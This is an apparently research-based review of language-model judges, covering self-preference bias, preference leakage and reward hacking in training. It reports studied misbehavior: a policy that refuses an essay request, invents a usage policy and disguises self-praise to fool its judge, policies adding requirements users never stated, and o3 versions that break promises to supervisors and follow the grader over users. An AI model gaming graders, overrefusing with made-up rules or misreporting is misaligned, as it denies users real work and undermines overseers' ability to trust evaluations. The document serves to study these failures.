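Rewriting the rules more clearly improved consistency. In earlier work from the same group, *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, five models applied 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, to 5,000 real chatbot scenarios. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that courts can settle such disagreements through appeals, while model training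 has no comparable process. Even when a rule is clearly worded, a judge can still overlook it in a long list.

Further training also made the judge more consistent. But a judge could become consistent by being as lenient when it checks single rules as when it checks the full list, so developers who train for consistency also need to test the judge on responses with known violations.

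## Whether judges favor their own and related models' outputs

A judge may favor a response because it or a related model wrote it. This bias matters most when a developer uses one model at several stages. Suppose the same model writes the responses in a set of preference pairs, labels them, and later scores a new model trained on those pairs. If the judge favors its own style, the new model can learn that style from the responses and labels, then receive a higher score even if people see no improvement.

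### The original claim

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles. Each model chose the better of two summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model. The prompt didn't reveal who wrote them. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave to its own summary.

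If two models agree about quality, the probabilities they give to their own summaries when compared with each other's should add up to 1. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.6 against GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own 0.4. In the experiment, the probabilities for each pair added up to more than 1, so each model scored its own summaries higher than the other model did. All three models favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

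Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's accuracy at this task above 90%, and the versions that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly. The researchers also labeled each summary with the model that wrote it, then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary mislabeled as their own, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

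The researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference. A more basic problem is that a model may prefer its own response because that response is better.

### When the question is too hard for the judge

Later studies dealt with this by counting only cases where a judge voted for its own response even though the other response was better. For example, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other models as gold-standard judges to decide which response was better.

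Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still isn't enough. If a judge answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, so it may be close to guessing when it compares a right answer with a wrong one. A judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer half the time, which looks like a strong bias even though who wrote the answer had no effect on the choice.

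Their solution is to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and see whether the vote changes:

Δ = s(own wrong answer, reference answer) − s(other model's wrong answer, reference answer)

Here, s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer over the second, and the reference answer is a better one from a third model. Roytburg and colleagues average Δ over all the questions the judge got wrong. If the average is clearly above zero, the judge favors its own answers more than the difficulty of the questions can explain.

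The table gives percentages for five cases. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, AlpacaEval contains everyday requests, and XSUM is one of the two news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. The middle column is the published vote for the judge's own answer minus the published difference.

| Judge and test | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
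|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B gives its own wrong answers a 35.5% probability of being better, almost exactly the same as it gives other models' wrong answers. Without this control, it would seem to favor itself. Qwen2.5-72B does favor its own wrong answers, by 19.3 points, a difference far too large to be chance even though it got only 50 questions wrong.

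A judge could also prefer its own wrong answer because it would reach that answer again, in which case it would prefer the same answer from another model too. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues used only responses from other models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

A repeat of four earlier studies with this control covered 54 combinations of judge and test. The judge's preference for its own answers was still statistically significant in 28 of them, compared with about three expected by chance. The control also changes which judges look worst. On a set of coding problems, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own wrong answers, but the largest difference once the control was applied.

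On the news summaries that started the debate, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was much more likely to vote for a worse summary if another model had written it than if GPT-4 had. This result is less certain than those from math or coding, because GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse than the reference. The control also doesn't match the two summaries on how much worse they are.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

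Roytburg and colleagues seem to say in their abstract that the results that stayed significant account for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier studies. They say nearly the opposite in their introduction, where they attribute 89.6% of it to judges' uncertainty.

The results table supports the introduction. It lists how much the measured bias fell after the control for each combination of judge and test. The bias fell by 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and by 68.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. On average, the control explains away 89.6% of the bias across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. The remaining 10.4% matches the figure in the paper's conclusion.

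The average understates the remaining bias in judges that favor themselves, because it includes judges that favor other models' wrong answers over their own, whose bias falls by more than 100%. In the 28 significant cases, the control explains about 75% of the original effect on average, so about a quarter remains.

### Whether stronger judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reliably reduce self-preference bias. They looked for pairs of equally good responses rather than comparing wrong answers. Each model responded to the same 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response out of 10. Two responses counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both suggested cleaning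 a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

Each model then judged its own responses against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure of bias is:

β = (share of pairs where the judge picks its own response both times) − (share of other models' pairs where it picks a designated response both times)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest preference for its own responses, picking them 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4% (β = 0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly favored other models' responses, picking its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. In all, eight models favored their own responses, nine favored those of other models, and three were close to neutral.

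Thirteen of the models could pick a clearly better response at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored themselves, four favored others, and three were nearly neutral. A newer version of a model can be more biased than an older one. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a β of 0.024, while its successor V3.2 had 0.226.

The baseline does not cancel out a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues meant it to. Each pair of other models' responses enters the baseline twice, once with each response as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. A judge that writes and favors long answers would therefore get a high β even if it favored another model's long answers just as much.

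The pairs may also be less equal than they look, because GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on the average response, twice the gap that counts as equal. The study is therefore good evidence that many judges favor or disfavor their own responses, but weaker evidence about why.

Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. Across four models that favored their own outputs, the bias (β) fell by 31.5% on average. Most of this reduction came from LongCat, whose β fell by 69.9%.

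### Grading against objective criteria

Self-preference should be harder to sustain when the judge only has to say whether a response meets a specific criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 judges and criteria that a program can check. These included instructions such as "no commas" from the IFEval benchmark and software tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

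The measure is a judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs divided by its average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and an average of 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both.

On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, including 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

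GPT-5's ratio probably exaggerates its bias. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the LiveCodeBench verdicts, so the ratio compares small error rates. GPT-5 also tends to fail only the hardest tests, where it is more likely to misjudge a program, while weaker models fail easy tests where the mistake is obvious. Roytburg and colleagues raised the same objection. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio doesn't control for it.

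The same study also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by people. Many of these criteria are subjective, so the study used the majority vote of five judges from different companies as the reference. Self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Differences this large could easily decide which of two leading models ranks higher. Judges were more prone to the bias on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

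On IFEval, the bias was much stronger when judges compared two responses directly than when they checked one against a list of criteria. Combining the verdicts of five judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

### AI-written work and human work

Judges can also prefer AI writing to human writing. In a Meta study described in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), judges preferred AI-written sections of computer science papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. A judge given a standard grading rubric instead scored the AI-written section higher every time. These results could reflect a preference for AI-written text in general rather than for a judge's own, and some of the AI-written sections may have been better.

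A clearer test would use tasks where people have already found the human work better. The research group Epoch AI has suitable tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard for employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier report on the project, explains that Epoch grades models on the same criteria it would apply to an employee, and that a score of 100% means the task is ready to be automated. In October, the best models averaged 65%. On one design task, Claude Fable 5.1 made a graph too cluttered to communicate its point, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

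If Fable judged the two graphs and chose its own over the designer's, the quality of its graph couldn't explain the choice, at least by Epoch's standard. Fable could also compare the designer's graph with another model's, which would show whether it favored its own work or AI work in general.

Judges' preference for their own and related models' outputs can be small when models wrote all the outputs being judged. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score stories. A judge's character changed its scores for identical stories, but judges only slightly favored stories from their own character or model family.

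### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model that learned from its writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe this as a kind of contamination, similar to having test questions in the training data. It can occur when the model that writes the training data (the generator) is related to the judge in one of three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it by fine-tuning the other or by training on its outputs.
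- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each responded to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of responses. They started from versions without instruction training to avoid traces of other models' data. The three models that wrote the responses then judged the fine-tuned "student" models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two sets of open-ended requests.

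The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same two students. If W(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, the score is:

L = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j) / A_j]

A_i and A_j are the average win rates that the two judges give to the students of models i and j, respectively. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's rating is 20% above it. Gemini's rating of its own student is also 20% above average, so the leakage score is 20%.

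This design avoids much of the problem with the early self-preference studies. Both judges evaluate the same responses, so a student that is simply better should do well with both.

With Mistral students, the average leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, respectively. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may judge outputs similarly, so that neither favors its own student more than the other does.

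The next table shows how the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair changed with the relationship between generator and judge. All figures are percentages.

| Generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
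| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model learned from the judge's outputs and then wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The judge favored this second model almost as much as one trained directly on its own outputs. A model could therefore get an inflated score from a judge whose outputs never appeared in its training data. The effect was much weaker when the judge and the model that wrote the training data were different models from the same family, and it nearly disappeared when the judge came from an older series, such as when GPT-3.5 judged a model trained on GPT-4o's outputs.

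Leakage also grew as a larger share of the training data came from the generator, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognize their own students' responses, they did about as well as guessing. A small classifier could identify which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing did have distinctive features. Rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. These results are evidence that shared style explains much of the judges' preference for their students, and that a judge can favor familiar text without being able to identify its author.

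### Bias passed on through labels alone

A judge that only labels preference pairs adds no text to the training data, and each label records only which response won. But a small, consistent preference can add up over thousands of labels. If a judge picks the response with bullet points in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, preference training will make bullet points more likely.

To test this, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on instructions and responses written by people. They then sampled two responses to each new instruction, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one, and trained Mistral on those choices with DPO. The leakage score averaged 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0), compared with 23.6% when the students trained on text written by the judges.

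Labels alone probably pass on some of a judge's preferences, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues tested this with only one pair of judges and one student model. They also tested students that saw a few examples of a judge's writing in the prompt but weren't trained on them, and got an average score of −2.7%. There is no obvious reason for examples to bias a judge against its own student, so this negative score is probably noise, and noise of that size could account for half of the 5.2%.

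The experiment also only measures whether a judge later favors the student. It doesn't show which traits the labels passed on, or whether labels could pass on a trait unrelated to the responses, such as a political opinion through labels on cooking questions. Researchers could test this by giving a judge a known trait, having it label pairs on other subjects, and checking whether the student picks up the trait.

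## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly, including responses that earn high scores by mistake. An error too rare to matter on a judge benchmark, where the responses are fixed, can therefore spread to nearly everything the policy writes.

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that the judge overrates. On a benchmark, this would lower the judge's accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. In training with GRPO, if seven responses in a group of eight score 6 and the one with the phrase scores 9, the response with the phrase gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A score of 6.1 would give it the same advantage, because GRPO rescales the differences within each group. If a run samples thousands of responses per step, the phrase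 will appear several times in each step, and training will make it more likely each time.

Earning a high score from the grader without doing the task well is called reward hacking.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models and used the large one only to measure the result, as the experiment's gold standard.

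The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

The gold score R followed simple formulas. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started:

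Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, and the gain is gone at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

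Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores one point higher is then half a point better on average, so quality still rises with the score, though more slowly. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must have some other pattern, such as overrating a particular kind of response that the policy can learn to write.

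*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to find how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm.

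Under this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The formula fits the measurements closely, but the experiments select among responses that a fixed model had already written. In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to write responses that its starting model almost never would.

### The Meta and Yale experiment

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which tested what happens when the judge is a language model. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard to score responses from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scored examples.

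Some of the Qwen3 judges learned to give a score with no reasoning. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, then went through a round of GRPO that mainly fixed formatting errors. Every judge's prompt included a warning to look for responses written to manipulate the grader and to treat them as very poor.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new instructions. A full run took about 120 hours, and the reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the policies did.

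The policies hacked every judge that gave scores without reasoning. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger training judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Going by the scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

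When the researchers then read the responses, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing its tasks. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused and cited a usage policy against the request. It then made up a usage policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. It formatted part of the text so that the praise seemed to come from someone else. The researchers inspected about 100 responses, and all of them used the same strategy.

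In the judgment printed in the paper, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, concluded that refusing was correct, and gave the response a 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times to describe this trick, but the trick still worked.

The sudden rise in gold scores was therefore probably the point where the policy learned the trick. The slower rise before it may have been real improvement, but the experiment has no other measure of quality to confirm this. The paper's examples come from Llama policies, so it is less clear how the two Qwen policies got their high scores.

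The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. On its 250 creative-writing requests, the small Llama policy scored 89.6%, near the top, even though it refused to write. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2%, Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's 500 harder requests, which include programming and math. The Qwen policies did worse than the Llama one.

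A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the benchmark's correction for style, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%. It used a different strategy, adding requirements that the user had never stated and then meeting them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the other response at a disadvantage.

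### Agreement with the gold standard and the result of training

Before using the judges in training, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched those of gpt-oss-120b on 738 responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' results with the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
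| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

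The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet training with the two had opposite results. Agreement was a poor guide to those results because it was measured on 738 responses from ordinary models doing ordinary tasks. Probably none of the responses cited an invented policy. Training moved the model toward outputs unlike any in that sample, and the agreement figure doesn't measure how a judge evaluates those.

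Giving the judge rubrics did not stop the policies from hacking it, even though it produced the highest agreement in the table. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria, which the 14B judge used both when it learned to score and when it supplied the reward. A KL penalty also failed to prevent hacking at all four strengths the researchers tried, which fits Gao and colleagues' earlier result.

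Judges that reasoned at greater length produced better policies. The 8B judge wrote an average of 43 tokens in its short version, 200 in its medium version and 982 in its long version. Policies trained with the medium version were better than those trained with the short one, most clearly with Qwen2.5, but on average they did not match those trained with the long version.

The most revealing change was to skip distillation, so that the judge learned to reason using only the gold standard's scores, not its reasoning. The 4B judge's agreement with the gold standard fell by less than one point, but a model trained with this judge hacked its reward instead of earning high scores from the gold standard. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential for training a good judge.

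A less flattering explanation is that a judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also copies its weaknesses. A trick that works on the judge will then often work on gpt-oss-120b too, which raises the gold score. A judge that learned from scores alone has different weaknesses, so tricks that exploit them don't raise the gold score. Both explanations could be true, but this one better fits what the Llama policy wrote. Even with reasoning, policies trained with the smallest judge (1.7B) still got worse by the gold standard, though less severely than those trained with the non-reasoning version.

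Math problems can be graded against known correct answers instead of a gold standard that can be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on GSM8K problems with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results, in percentages, for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

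| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

A better judge did less damage, but even the best one did not improve the policy. The judge may not be the reason, since rewarding correct answers directly brought this policy no clear gain either. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers but showed no detectable gain from any judge. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often nearly right. In one, every step is correct until the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

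Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers later (a correlation of −0.69). The relationship is loose, though. Before training, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen judge with 3 billion both ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 84% of the time. Late in training, the Llama judge accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers and the Qwen judge accepted 86%. A judge's benchmark score can help a developer rule out bad judges, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers a particular judge will accept later in training.

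### Experiments and leaderboards with one strong judge

Experiments like these use a strong judge as the gold standard because human ratings are expensive. If the policy fools only the training judge, the gold score falls and exposes the problem, but if it fools both judges, the experiment looks like a success. Liu and colleagues discovered that their policy had fooled both only by reading its responses, so rising scores from a strong judge are, on their own, weak evidence that a policy improved.

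Leaderboards have the same weakness. The Llama policies had never trained against GPT-4.1 or on Arena-Hard's format. The first policy learned from a 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated gpt-oss-120b, but the trick still transferred, perhaps partly because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A developer could therefore climb a leaderboard through such a trick without knowing it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a smaller effect of this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, using rewards from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge. In one version, they added a bonus for responses that contained self-praise.

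The policy trained with the bonus dropped from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, where programs check whether a response follows its instructions. Its Arena-Hard score hardly changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. The policy trained without the bonus rose to 33.3 on IFBench and fell to 8.5 on Arena-Hard. The policy that had become worse at following instructions therefore scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one that had not, although a gap of two points could be chance.

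Adding more judges may not fix the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers, and train on the results with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou prevented the model from reasoning before it answered.

Other judges then graded the same answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of the wrong ones, up from 48% before the answering model was trained, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over three runs.

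Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share. But if the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would still have passed about 47% of the wrong answers in the first run. Most of the panel's failure therefore comes from each judge's own leniency, and a panel of stricter judges could do much better. The same judge was also far stricter when it had to settle on its own answer before using the answer it was grading.

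The risk also depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, and let TPR and FPR be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's total acceptance rate is then:

acceptance = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

If a policy's accuracy is a, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed it by at most 1 − a, reached when the judge accepts everything. At 20% accuracy, the judge can overstate the policy's success by up to 80 points. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the overstatement could be at most about 16 points. The measured overstatement was 8.6 points. Judge rewards are therefore most dangerous on tasks the policy usually fails, which are also the tasks where developers most want improvement.

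### Pleasing the grader as a general habit

The policies described so far learned particular tricks that happened to score well. A policy might instead learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026). It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves its grader acts the same as one that serves its users.

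The researchers tested for it by creating a conflict. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, OpenAI's automated code grader rewards single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leaders want double ones. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated:

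grader gap = (share using single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share using single quotes when the leaders prefer them)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that ignores both sides has a gap of 0. Using two opposed preferences matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model that cared about users might assume that users wanted the same thing.

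Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU regulation. When two of the others conflicted, the models' preference between them changed much less, so the shift was specific to the grader.

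Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
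|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it learned from any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. They made it willing to be honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leaders did not.

The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap on a choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

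The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the grader in the documents is an automated code grader, not a judge that reads essays. Training with a judge plausibly has a similar effect, since guessing what the grader rewards helps a policy score well under almost any grader. A policy with this habit could search for a judge's weaknesses deliberately instead of finding them by chance. It might also behave well on safety tests only because it expects them to be graded. Repeating the measurement on policies trained with language-model judges would show whether they develop the habit too.

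### Where judge rewards improved models

Training a model on a judge's rewards can help it. When Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations without adding a bias to the judge, its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4. However, the training used that same dataset, and the model's score on a general writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The model also gained 1.6 points on IFBench, which is a more independent measure because programs check the responses, but a gain that small is little more than noise.

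These successes are compatible with the failures, because a short training run can benefit from a judge that the model would hack in a longer one. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, and with the larger judges in the Meta and Yale study, the gold score rose before it fell. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising even after the gold score starts to fall.

Judges have done best where they can check a response against something outside it, such as a known answer. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a reasoning judge gave better results than a rule-based checker on general reasoning questions. FARE also gave better results than a rule-based checker when it compared answers with known ones. Judges are harder to persuade on these tasks, because a wrong answer won't match the known one, however confident it sounds.

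Mathematical proofs are a harder case, since a proof can reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to find errors in proofs and used its verdicts to reward a second model that wrote proofs. Another check tested whether the reported errors were real. DeepSeek alternated between improving the judge and the proof writer, so the judge did not stay fixed while the proof writer learned to get around it. The resulting model did well on competition mathematics, which is good evidence that rewards from a judge can work for proofs as well as final answers.

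Training the judge for the task can also help. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to write plans for another model to carry out. Half of the reward depends on whether the plan works and half on a score for the quality of its reasoning. Average accuracy was 54.9% when that score came from a reward model trained to tell sound reasoning from subtly altered versions, compared with 51.5% when it came from a Qwen judge that used the same rubric but was not trained for the task. The comparison supports training the judge, but it doesn't show how much either judge added to the reward for a plan that works.

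For models that operate a computer, the judge can inspect the result directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ProRe, in which the judge runs its own checks in the live environment instead of reading a record of what the model did. If the task was to change a setting, for example, the judge could open the settings page to check. These checks made the rewards more accurate and raised models' task completion rate. The survey still lists keeping a judge reliable through long training as an open problem.

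## Why some judge errors are exploited and others are not

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) showed that many judges accept nearly empty responses as correct, even when the prompt includes the reference answer. The researchers noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept rewarding them.

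They then tried ten such responses on five sets of questions. The average false-positive rate was about 80% for Llama 3 70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% for OpenAI's o1.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a lot in math, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts sometimes made things worse, raising Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%. A judge that sees the question may solve the problem itself and then credit the response with the answer, which would explain both results.

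### Training on truncated answers

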